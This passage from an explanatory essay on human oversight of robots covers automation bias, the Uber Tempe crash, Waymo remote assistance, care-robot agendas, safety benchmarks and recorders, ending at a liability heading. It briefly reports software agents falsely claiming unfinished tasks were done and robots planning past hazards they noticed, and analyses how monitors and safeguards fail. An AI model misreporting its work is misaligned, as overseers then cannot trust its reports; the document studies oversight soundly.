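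Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured the second kind. They gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Expertise reduced the effect but did not come close to removing it. The radiologists had still images and no hurry, while a robot's supervisor often has to judge a moving scene quickly.

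Supervisors also need time to take over. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of drivers resuming control of automated cars. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower if they had been holding a phone or looking at something other than the road.

The evidence on skill is more mixed. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying skills had held up fairly well after years of automation. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28% of unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22%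 afterwards. Bainbridge would have predicted this fall, though other changes at the clinics might explain some of it.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with a paid safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to find their causes and does not assign legal blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's own data:

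| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
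| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the car planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, so an emergency, but the software held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber had trained them with motorised dummies that moved into the road.

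Uber had deliberately programmed the delay in braking because its engineers feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When avoiding a collision required hard braking, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard and gave the driver a chance to take over, but it did not alert her when this second began. If full braking could still prevent the collision afterwards, the car would brake. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

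Vasquez was looking down, towards where she had put her phone, from about six seconds before the impact until one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). Her video streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight.

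Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. The driver would have had to notice her without the alert, which came only 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brakes in self-driving mode, because the car's original radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The automatic brakes prevented a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

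About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car. It gave the remaining driver a tablet for noting unusual events, so her job now gave her a reason to look away from the road. A camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, even though checks in the previous year had caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to deal with complacency, as well as Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight. It called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the drop in attention when a system rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode.

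Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. According to NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on one phone while the show played on another.

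### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, even though she had limited control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had kept the reactor running.

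Elish opens with the Tempe crash, which had happened the year before and is a less clear case than Three Mile Island. The plant's operators were trying to do their job with misleading instruments, whereas Vasquez could have seen Herzberg if she had been looking. She deserved some blame, but the operators at Three Mile Island also made mistakes, and Elish's argument requires only that the operator takes blame that belongs to others. Vasquez was the only person to face criminal charges, although Uber had chosen a design that relied on constant human attention, removed the second employee and seldom checked whether the first was watching.

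Better evidence about supervisors could make this less common. If a company knows that attention fades within half an hour and still relies on an attentive driver in its safety case, it can foresee the kind of accident that will follow. A driver who watches television is still at fault, but the company can't easily claim that her lapse was a surprise.

Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, finds the same danger for people who supervise swarms of rescue drones. Software combines and ranks what the drones detect before the operator sees any of it. She may still be formally responsible for a decision that she no longer has a practical chance to question. Longo recommends that organisations assign responsibility to specific roles in advance, because otherwise blame tends to fall on whoever was nearest the controls.

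### Following a robot that has already failed

Supervisors might watch a robot more carefully if its mistakes made them trust it less. Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) tested whether people stop trusting a robot that has failed. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, but for half of them it first went into the wrong room and circled there. While the participant completed a questionnaire, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. Outside the room, the robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. The participant had come in through a different door, which had an exit sign.

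All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier. The researchers then tested more obvious robot failures with small groups. In one version, the robot pointed into a dark room whose doorway was partly blocked by furniture. Two of six people squeezed in, two stood beside the robot until an experimenter fetched them, and two left the way they had come.

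Nobody in the experiment faced the same smoke without a robot, so we can't tell how many people would have used the back exit anyway. Some participants may also have guessed that a university would not really endanger them. In the same team's earlier on-screen experiments, people were much less willing to follow a robot that had just made a mistake.

Serena Booth and colleagues (2017) also found that trust depends on the situation. They placed a robot outside a locked student residence at Harvard and had it ask people to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone did so, compared with 10 of 14 groups. When the robot carried food and appeared to be making a delivery, 16 of 21 people who were alone let it in. People may trust a robot more because of an official-looking role than because of any evidence that it is reliable, and a care-home robot has such a role every day.

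### Remote assistants for robotaxis

Robotaxis have no safety driver, but people still help them from a distance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, draws on answers that seven American companies gave the senator in early 2026. When a car cannot proceed or its software is uncertain how to, remote assistants respond to its queries, approve a manoeuvre or suggest a way round. They generally do not steer or brake, but Tesla's assistants can drive a car at up to 10 mph. Waymo has said that its assistants can see live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what its software has detected.

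This arrangement avoids part of the vigilance problem, because the car requests help and nobody has to watch an uneventful road. But the assistant has to understand an unfamiliar street within seconds. The arrangement also fails if the car's software is confident but wrong, because the car then doesn't request help, just as Uber's software never asked Vasquez what was crossing the road.

Connection delays are short but not trivial. Waymo reported average one-way delays of 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those overseas, who make up half the total. A car at 35 mph travels about four metres in 250 milliseconds. May Mobility's worst-case delay was 500 milliseconds. Many of the cars pull over if they lose contact, which is sensible if there is somewhere safe to stop.

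Every company refused to disclose how often its assistants intervene. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey gives no figure for how many cars each assistant handles, and such a figure would mean little without the intervention rate. If each car needed one minute of help an hour, 30 cars would keep an assistant busy half the time, but they would overwhelm her if they all needed help at once. Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut darkened the traffic lights. Waymo said that a surge of requests for confirmation had created a backlog, and that the delays had added to congestion.

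### The stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an evaluation in October 2025 after a news report that a Waymo car had failed to stay stopped for a bus in Atlanta. Schools in Austin, Texas, reported 19 violations by Waymo cars that school year. According to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, the schools wrote that five of these came after Waymo had assured them by letter that software updates were in place. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update that it said it had finished installing in November.

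The violations continued, and the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did, and nobody was hurt.

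Markey's office suggested that a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence might explain the mistake. Neither seems likely to fully explain it. The assistant was in Michigan, not overseas, and a delay of a fraction of a second should not have mattered much when the bus was standing still with its lights flashing. The investigators have not yet determined the cause.

The companies had all told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car followed it. It had enough evidence to stop and ask, but then accepted a one-word answer that contradicted what that evidence suggested. Briggs and Scheutz's robot made a similar mistake when it walked off the desk because someone promised to catch it.

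Official reports describe a remote assistant's wrong answer in one incident, while the recall concerned the software, so it would be wrong to blame assistants for the whole series. Another Waymo car passed a bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the remedy was adequate. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), so the query may show how often an assistant was involved.

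Assistants can be more useful once a car has stopped. The NTSB found that after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The car had braked by itself, and no assistant could have reacted in time.

### What effective oversight requires

Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) proposed four conditions for effective human oversight. The supervisor must have enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to information about the situation, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role.

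The four conditions explain why a person can be present and still not be supervising. Vasquez had causal power, because touching the brake or the wheel would have given her control of the car. She could see the road if she looked, but she could not know that the software kept changing its classification of what was in front of the car. She most clearly failed the condition of self-control, though the job made it hard to meet. The assistant in Michigan also had causal power, since one word was enough to move the car, but either lacked an important fact, misread it or answered carelessly.

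The need for supervisors to have fitting intentions is easy to overlook. A carer may want residents to be safe but still hesitate to stop the robot when a lift looks doubtful, because her manager complains that each stop makes dinner late. More training would not help her much. Her manager would have to stop penalising her for false alarms.

A home can check these conditions before an accident. It can time how long a carer takes to reach the stop button from another room, ask her what the robot is doing and why, and review how often she has stopped it and what happened to her afterwards. If she needs six seconds to reach the button and the water burns a resident in three, she lacks causal power over that danger, regardless of her job description.

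### What helps a supervisor

Before it resumed testing in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car again, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and expanded its training. A new camera system alerted the driver and a supervisor whenever the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. Uber also kept Volvo's automatic brakes on, stopped suppressing emergency braking and tested at no more than 25 mph. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the problems, but it did not measure how much each one helped.

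Research supports some of these changes more than others. Turns even shorter than four hours would probably be better, since Bainbridge thought people could keep watch for only half an hour. A second person can share the work but may assume that the first is watching. In a 2000 study by Skitka and colleagues, pairs were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation had not flagged. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing what the machine had missed.

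In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, people took over faster when alerts used sound or vibration than when they were purely visual. But alerts help only if they come early enough and are usually right. Uber held its alert back to avoid false alarms, which left the driver with no useful warning. Bainbridge warns that too many flashing red lights confuse operators, and recommends that automatic systems fail obviously instead of hiding a gradual decline by compensating for it.

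Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) reduced overreliance more successfully with designs that made people think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the machine's, although people liked the most effective designs least. A remote assistant could similarly say what she sees before being shown the car's assessment. This would take longer, so it suits a stopped car better than a moving one.

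To keep operators from losing their skills, Bainbridge suggests letting them control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that isn't possible, having them practise on a simulator. In a care home, carers could do some of the lifting and bathing themselves each week. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so for extreme situations she recommends teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice at work. The time spent on training could reduce the savings for a company that bought robots to cut staff costs.

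Some failures happen too fast for a human supervisor to catch. Bainbridge argues that a process that can fail within seconds needs an automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if no reliable automatic response is possible and failure would be unacceptable. Baum and colleagues, writing about software agents, would move much of the supervisor's effort from monitoring to setting limits beforehand and reviewing results afterwards, because monitoring is the hardest part of the job to sustain.

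### Whether a poor supervisor is better than none

One might reply that a supervisor who catches only half of a robot's errors is still useful. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that people's ability to adapt is an asset, and that few safety measures would work without it. For example, a carer may notice that a resident looks pale, which no one thought to program the robot to check. The reply is right if having a supervisor can only increase the number of errors caught.

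But a supervisor can also interrupt or change actions that were correct. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. The carer corrects half of the wrong ones and spoils 0.2% of the right ones. She prevents 50 errors and causes about 20, so the home is better off with her. Then the manufacturer improves the robot until only 10 decisions are wrong. Even if the carer is as alert as before, she now prevents 5 errors and still causes about 20. In general, adding her makes outcomes worse when

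(1 − p) × f × K > p × d × H

where p is the share of the robot's decisions that are wrong, d is the share of wrong ones she corrects, f is the share of right ones she spoils, H is the average harm from an uncorrected error and K is the average harm from a spoiled decision. In the example, she remains worthwhile only if an uncorrected error does about four times as much harm as a spoiled decision. Since people pay less attention to machines that rarely fail, d will probably fall as the robot improves, and the harm ratio will have to be higher still.

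Experiments on decision-making show a similar pattern. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve on the person's results when the person was better at the task than the AI, but to fall short of the AI's results when the AI was better. Most of the tasks involved judging information on a screen, so they are only a rough guide to supervising a robot.

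A supervisor's presence can also do harm if it persuades a company to remove other protections. Uber relied on Vasquez in place of the Volvo's automatic braking and a second employee, and one tired or bored person was a poor substitute for both. Taking her out of the unfinished car and changing nothing else would surely have made it more dangerous, but a supervisor should be compared with whatever else the same money and effort could have provided.

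The danger also depends on what the supervisor is allowed to do. Wrongly telling a robotaxi to stay behind a school bus usually causes a short delay, but wrongly telling it to go may endanger a child in the road. A company could let a single remote assistant hold a car back, but require a second person to confirm before the car passes a bus whose signals it has detected.

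## Setting limits before the robot acts

A company that requires a second person to confirm before a robotaxi passes a school bus has decided in advance how to handle that situation. Baum and colleagues explain why people who oversee software agents also need to decide such things beforehand.

Their example is again the research head whose software agent handles dozens of her emails an hour. If she approved every reply, she would be doing her own email again with an extra step. She could look at monthly totals, but these come too late and leave out too much. Suppose the agent declines meetings when her diary is full. Her students tend to ask at short notice, so they keep losing out to journalists and collaborators who booked earlier. Each refusal is reasonable, but after some weeks her students have had hardly any supervision. She might not have noticed even if she had approved every refusal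 herself, because the harm came from all of them together.

Both problems are worse with a robot, because nobody can approve its every movement and a monthly review cannot undo a scald.

### A written agenda

Baum and colleagues propose that the principal write a normative agenda. It lists the purposes the agent should pursue and sets authorisation boundaries on what it may do and use. It also includes considerations to guide the agent where those rules give no clear answer, and escalation triggers, which are conditions under which it must stop and consult a person. The agenda puts the principal's distal reasons, such as her long-term plans and the duties of her job, into a form the agent can follow.

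Baum and colleagues do not ask for a complete agenda, which nobody could write. Much of an agenda comes from the principal's roles, and many entries are defaults that allow exceptions. For example, the research head normally turns down unsolicited media requests, but not if the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator.

For example, a robot might act for an 82-year-old woman who lives alone, had a fall last winter and takes tablets three times a day. She is the robot's principal, and she writes the agenda with her daughter and a visiting nurse.

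| Part | Her agenda |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Keep her safe at home. Save her effort on housework. If these conflict, safety comes first. |
| Authorisation boundaries | It may carry up to 5 kg and use the microwave, but not the hob. It may bring her tablet box but not take tablets out of it. It may throw away only what she has approved. It may open the door only to her daughter and the nurse. It stays out of the bathroom unless she calls. |
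| Considerations | She dislikes reminders in front of guests. Visitors should know that the robot has a camera. She may take risks with her own comfort, such as sitting up late in a cold room. |
| Escalation triggers | If the tablet box does not match the robot's record, call the nurse. If she is on the floor or does not answer twice, call the emergency line. If a stranger wants to come in, ask her. If the robot is unsure what an object is and a mistake could hurt her, ask her. |

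One Sunday, the robot brings the tablet box with her breakfast and records that she has taken the morning dose. At eleven a neighbour comes for coffee. The robot mentions its camera and, because there is a guest, puts off reminding the woman to drink more water. At noon she asks for fried eggs. The robot is not allowed to use the hob, so it offers to scramble eggs in the microwave instead.

At half past twelve the robot brings the box again and finds the lunchtime compartment empty, although it has no record of her taking that dose. She says she hasn't taken it. This is one of the triggers, so the robot calls the nurse instead of reminding her to take her tablets. The nurse asks her to check her pockets, and she finds the tablets in her cardigan, where she put them when the neighbour arrived. Without the trigger, she might have taken a second set from the bottle and found the first set later.

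That evening she and her daughter go through a summary of the robot's first month. The robot fetched 31 things for her that day, compared with 12 a day in the first week, and she now walks about half as far as she did. It broke no rule, and none of the triggers covered this change. She had asked for each item or accepted the robot's offer to fetch it. She had told the robot to save her effort, and had not thought to write down that she wanted to keep walking.

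They add a third purpose, helping her stay mobile. When she can safely fetch something herself, the robot will now offer to walk beside her. They also add an alert to the nurse if her walking falls by a fifth within two weeks.

### The cycle and its failures

Baum and colleagues describe three phases: writing the agenda (specification), letting the robot work under it (runtime) and reviewing the results (inspection). Each inspection informs the next version of the agenda. It can reveal something the principal cared about but never wrote down, such as the walking, or cases the agenda did not cover. It also gives other people a chance to object. The neighbour, for instance, might say that hearing about a camera is not the same as agreeing to it. Some reviews can happen daily, while others should follow a change in circumstances, such as a stay in hospital.

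The cycle can fail in four ways, and who has to answer depends on which one occurred:

| Failure | Example in her home | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: the agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | It leaves out her wish to keep walking | The principal |
| Translation: the system does not turn the agenda into something the robot can follow | The 5 kg limit applies to each arm, so the robot lifts 10 kg with both | The provider |
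| Compliance: the robot breaks a limit that its software holds correctly | It turns on the hob because she asks for fried eggs | The provider |
| Inspection: nobody compares what the robot did with the agenda | The daughter skips the summary, or it runs to 400 pages | The principal for skipping it, the provider for making it unreadable |

The boundary between the first two is less clear than it looks in the table. If the agenda forbids throwing away "anything she values" and the robot bins an old birthday card, the provider will blame the vague rule, while the family will say the robot judged badly, and both may be right. Clear examples in the agenda would help, as would a trial run in which the robot lists what it would throw away.

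### Three kinds of enforcement

An agenda has no effect unless something makes the robot keep to it. Baum and colleagues describe three ways to do this and think people should combine them.

Engineers can train the model so that it tends to act on the agenda, even in cases that no rule covers. Training makes good behaviour likely but does not guarantee it, so an unusual request or room may still lead to a bad result.

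Engineers can also build constraints into the decision process. In an architecture by Jahn and colleagues, one module works out which types of action are permissible, another chooses the most effective plan that uses only those types, and a guard blocks any other action. The guard does this however highly the planning module rates the action, but it depends on correct information. If a faulty sensor reports that boiling water is lukewarm, the guard will let the robot pour it.

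Other limits lie outside the decision process, such as a cap on the arm's force, a thermostatic valve on the tap, a stop button or a monitor that calls a person. A mechanical force cap works even when all the software is wrong, but it doesn't prevent harmful actions that need little force, such as handing over the wrong tablets. A stop button works only if someone presses it in time and the robot can stop safely at that point.

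Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares such layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. The company designs its models to stop work when a person enters their operating area, but warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

The comparison assumes that the safeguards have different weaknesses. Suppose the trained model and the guard each miss 2% of hazards. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 0.04% of hazards. But if they rely on the same camera and its lens is smeared, both could miss close to 2%. A force cap is valuable partly because it does not depend on the camera.

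### How developers write and test limits

Developers often give a robot's model its limits in ordinary language. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested instructions such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". The paper's benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, takes its limits partly from industrial safety standards, including guidance on how much power and force a robot may use near people. An earlier version of the benchmark, ASIMOV, accompanied work on "robot constitutions", which are broader sets of written rules.

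To test these limits, the researchers paired them with 164 generated images and asked models to point, for example, to everything the robot could safely lift. A model violated a limit if it pointed to an object the limit ruled out. The models available in September 2025 did so in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They had the most trouble with limits that depended on the shape and type of the robot's gripper.

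The models did much better when they only had to read about danger. Given short scenarios based on American hospital reports, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, the three leading models identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. The best score for judging how a proposed action would affect the danger was only 74%. Two of the three also did far worse with videos of hazards than with written descriptions. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally did worse than large ones.

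Training helped a good deal. Jindal and colleagues used 200 examples to teach a robotics model to list every object in the image and mark whether each met the limit before answering. They also penalised it for pointing to a forbidden object. The trained model violated fewer limits than any major model they tested, and its reasoning was half as long as before.

Scores have since risen sharply. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, sets out Google DeepMind's results from July 2026 for its reasoning models, Gemini Robotics ER, and two general-purpose models:

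| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people within 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (April 2026) | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (July 2026) | 97.9% | 93.0% |

In April, a model built for robots was much worse at following safety instructions than general-purpose models, but three months later its successor was the best of the four. A family therefore could not have used the word "robotics" in a model's name to judge how well it follows safety instructions. Even the best model fails about one in 48 instruction tests and one in 14 proximity tests, which is a good reason to keep the force cap.

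These tests mostly measure what a model perceives and concludes. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports a demonstration closer to real work, in which the model stopped a humanoid when someone came near and let it resume only when the area was clear. The ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark, released at the same time, tests whether the model refuses unsafe actions and can predict that a task is impossible, both skills that an escalation trigger needs.

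A robot may recognise a hazard and still fail to act on it. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of research on robot models, describes a 2024 benchmark in which the most cautious of eight software planners refused only 10% of explicitly hazardous tasks. Current models may do far better, but the survey also cites a later benchmark in which many agents noticed a hazard and then planned as if it were not there.

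Few tests cover what happens to a limit over a robot's working life. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026) is an exception. It checks whether safeguards still work under stress, including when a robot recovers from a failure or receives an upgrade. Upgrades matter for the woman's agenda because an overnight update could change how the robot interprets a rule she has not edited. Most of the 121 studies that Sárosi (2025) reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* concerned physical safety instead, and the review found that work on safety standards lagged behind the technology.

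### When one robot passes a task to another

The agenda so far governs one robot, but robots increasingly work in teams. Gemini Robotics ER 2, for example, lets different machines hand tasks to each other. Haklidir (2026) argues in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* that a person's consent loses meaning as a task passes from robot to robot. She may change her mind as time passes, and the later robots do not know what conditions she attached. Each robot may also interpret vague words a little more broadly than the last, until the result is something she never agreed to. If that result is a physical action, it may be impossible to undo.

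In Haklidir's main example, a hospital patient agrees that a robot nurse may help with "daily care". The nurse robot asks a pharmacy robot to deliver medication, and the pharmacy robot has a bedside robot give it to the patient. Three hours have passed since the patient agreed. Haklidir proposes a risk score that adds up four factors, each between 0 and 1 and each with a weight:

| Factor | Weight | Giving the medication | Moving a pillow |
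|---|---|---|---|
| How irreversible the action is | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Time since consent (3 hours out of a maximum of 8) | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Length of the chain (out of a maximum of 5) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| How vague the consent was | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Risk score | | 0.495 | 0.215 |

Above a threshold of 0.45, the robot must ask the patient again. It therefore asks about the medication but moves the pillow without asking.

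The result depends heavily on numbers that Haklidir chose for illustration. If the robot brought the medication after one hour instead of three, the score would fall to 0.445 and the robot would not have to ask, even though "daily care" would cover medication no better in that case.

The proposed remedy, a system called CoRVE, combines the score with a structured record of who consented, to which actions, where, for how long and with what exceptions. This record would show that the patient never authorised medication, which seems a much better reason to ask her than a score of 0.495. It also includes whether she allowed the robot to pass the task on. The default is no, which would have stopped the chain at the first handover.

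CoRVE also tracks every handover and requires fresh consent for any action it classes as irreversible, whatever the score. This works well in another of Haklidir's examples. A resident tells her home's main robot to "keep the house tidy". It passes the kitchen to a second robot, which arranges for a third to throw out expired food. CoRVE halts the disposal and shows the resident a list of the items, which may well include something she wants to keep, such as a jar of her sister's jam.

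The same rule would be hard to apply in personal care, because Haklidir's examples of irreversible actions include physical contact with a vulnerable person. A robot helping a frail man to dress would have to ask for approval before guiding each arm into a sleeve. Haklidir recognises that people who get too many requests start approving them without thinking. The system also cannot tell whether someone agreed under pressure, and it does not yet handle withdrawal of consent. That is a serious omission, because a patient who tells the nurse robot to stop needs the bedside robot to stop too. Haklidir presents the design as a conceptual framework, so there is no evidence yet of how it performs on a robot.

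Human teams also pass on tasks under vague consent. They manage partly because staff have shared training and can ask one another why something matters, as Baum and colleagues say of delegation between people. Robots could get some of the same benefit if each handover included the full agenda, exceptions and triggers as well as the task. The patient could then consent once to ordinary help with dressing, and the robots would ask again only about something new.

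### What the robot has to record

Inspection depends on a record of what the robot did. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes a rugged unit that continuously stores sensor data, motor commands and relevant internal states, with the date and time. When it is full, it overwrites the oldest data. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) says the box must also record the steps of the robot's ethical reasoning, so an investigator can find out why the robot made a wrong decision.

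*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for a data recorder that covers near misses as well as accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) shows how investigators might use such a recorder. Volunteers acted out an accident involving a robotic frame worn on the upper body. Other volunteers interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, then compared their accounts with the recorded data to try to establish what had happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. They needed both kinds of evidence because a log can record how the frame moved but not what its wearer was trying to do.

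A recorder for the woman's robot should also store which version of the agenda was in force, which rules the robot applied, what orders it received and who responded to each trigger. The robot's own reports are not enough. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which software agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. A robot can also make a false report because it misjudges how much of a task it has completed. Shown a moment from a video of a task, Gemini Robotics ER 2 correctly identified which fifth of the task it came from only 57.4% of the time, and the other models tested did worse. A weight sensor in the tablet box would be better evidence that the tablets had been removed than the robot's report that it had delivered them.

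How long to keep the data depends on its purpose. Flight recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours and some car recorders as little as 30 seconds, which may be enough to explain a crash. Neither would reveal that someone has been walking less for a month. The robot therefore needs two records, a detailed one that it soon overwrites and a much less detailed one that it keeps for months. The second could hold only daily counts of steps and errands. Even that would reveal a lot about her life, so the agenda should also state who may read it.

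### Control on paper

An agenda can look like control without providing any. A care home could produce a well-written document and have a manager sign a review every month while the robot behaves as it did before. Baum and colleagues accept this danger and say only that their framework makes empty oversight easier to recognise. An outsider could apply the tracking test by changing a rule and seeing whether the robot's behaviour changes. A year of reviews without a single revision would also be suspicious.

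Another objection is that the worst cases may be the ones nobody foresaw. A trigger for unfamiliar situations helps only if the robot recognises them as unfamiliar. Baum and colleagues cite evidence that language models handle ready-made moral problems well but struggle to pick out what matters in a confusing scene. They rely on repeated inspection to fill the gaps, which suits slow harms like losing the ability to walk. Inspection is much less useful against a fire, because the family would discover the missing rule only once the fire had happened.

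When a harm can't be undone, it is safer to list what the robot may do and have it ask about everything else. Under the woman's agenda, the robot may admit two named people and has to ask about anyone else. A list of unwelcome visitors would have left out a thief the robot had never met. Listing what is allowed leads to more questions, though, and if the robot asks too often, she will learn to say yes without listening.

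The most serious objection is that agendas shift work and responsibility to people who are not equipped for them. Many people could not write a good agenda, and some could not read one. Google DeepMind tells testers of its robotics models that they are responsible for safe use. That may be fair to an engineering firm, but it would not be fair to an 82-year-old woman. Her position would be even worse if, as Baum and colleagues hold, a principal is answerable for harm within her role even when she was not at fault.

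They admit that the cycle demands a lot and will fail if the principal has no support. They suggest software that lets her test a draft agenda in simulation, and they leave open whether providers should supply default agendas. Defaults that nurses and manufacturers wrote together would spare her most of the work, and their writers should answer for them. But most people would probably keep the defaults, so a few companies could decide how much risk thousands of old people may take at home. Publishing the defaults would at least let residents and their families challenge them.

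Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single human principal and say that it does not yet extend to institutions or to several people who share oversight. It therefore does not yet cover a care home, which is an institution with many residents. The home could write a common agenda and let each resident add to it, but somebody would still have to decide which entries a resident may change.

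Baum and colleagues conclude that owners should not deploy a high-risk system until it can hold a proper agenda, let people inspect what it did and promptly take up their revisions. A robot's owner can decide this task by task. The woman could let her robot carry the laundry now and leave the tablets to the nurse until the robot has a recorder that someone can read.

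## How law divides liability for robots

The woman's robot can hurt someone even while doing a job that seems safe, such as carrying laundry. Suppose it comes downstairs with a full basket blocking its lower camera and walks into her neighbour, who is sitting on the stairs to tie his shoe. He falls and breaks his wrist. He misses two months of work and wants someone to pay for his treatment and lost wages.

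He can't sue the robot, because it has no legal personality. He could sue the woman or the manufacturer, and what he has to prove depends on the kind of claim he brings.

### Three claims for one broken wrist

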